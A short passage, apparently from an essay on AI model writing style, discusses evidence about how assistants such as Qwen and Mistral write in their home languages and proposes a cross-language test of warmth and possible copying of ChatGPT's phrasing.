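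There is even less evidence about how these assistants write in their home languages. Davey and colleagues found that Qwen's answers in Chinese varied little, and took this as a sign that models become more uniform in the languages they handle best. This finding doesn't show how warm or cold the answers were. Desai and colleagues included French but not Chinese, and gave no separate figure for Mistral's French.

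A direct test would put the same everyday questions, some practical and some distressing, to Qwen and DeepSeek in Chinese, to Mistral in French, and to ChatGPT and Claude in both languages. It should include models from before and after the reported copying, and native speakers should rate the answers for warmth, flattery and foreign-sounding phrasing. If Qwen started using ChatGPT's odd phrase "I will catch you steadily" with Chinese users, that would point to copying. If it had always comforted them with phrases that Chinese speakers already use, the warmth would have at least one source outside California.
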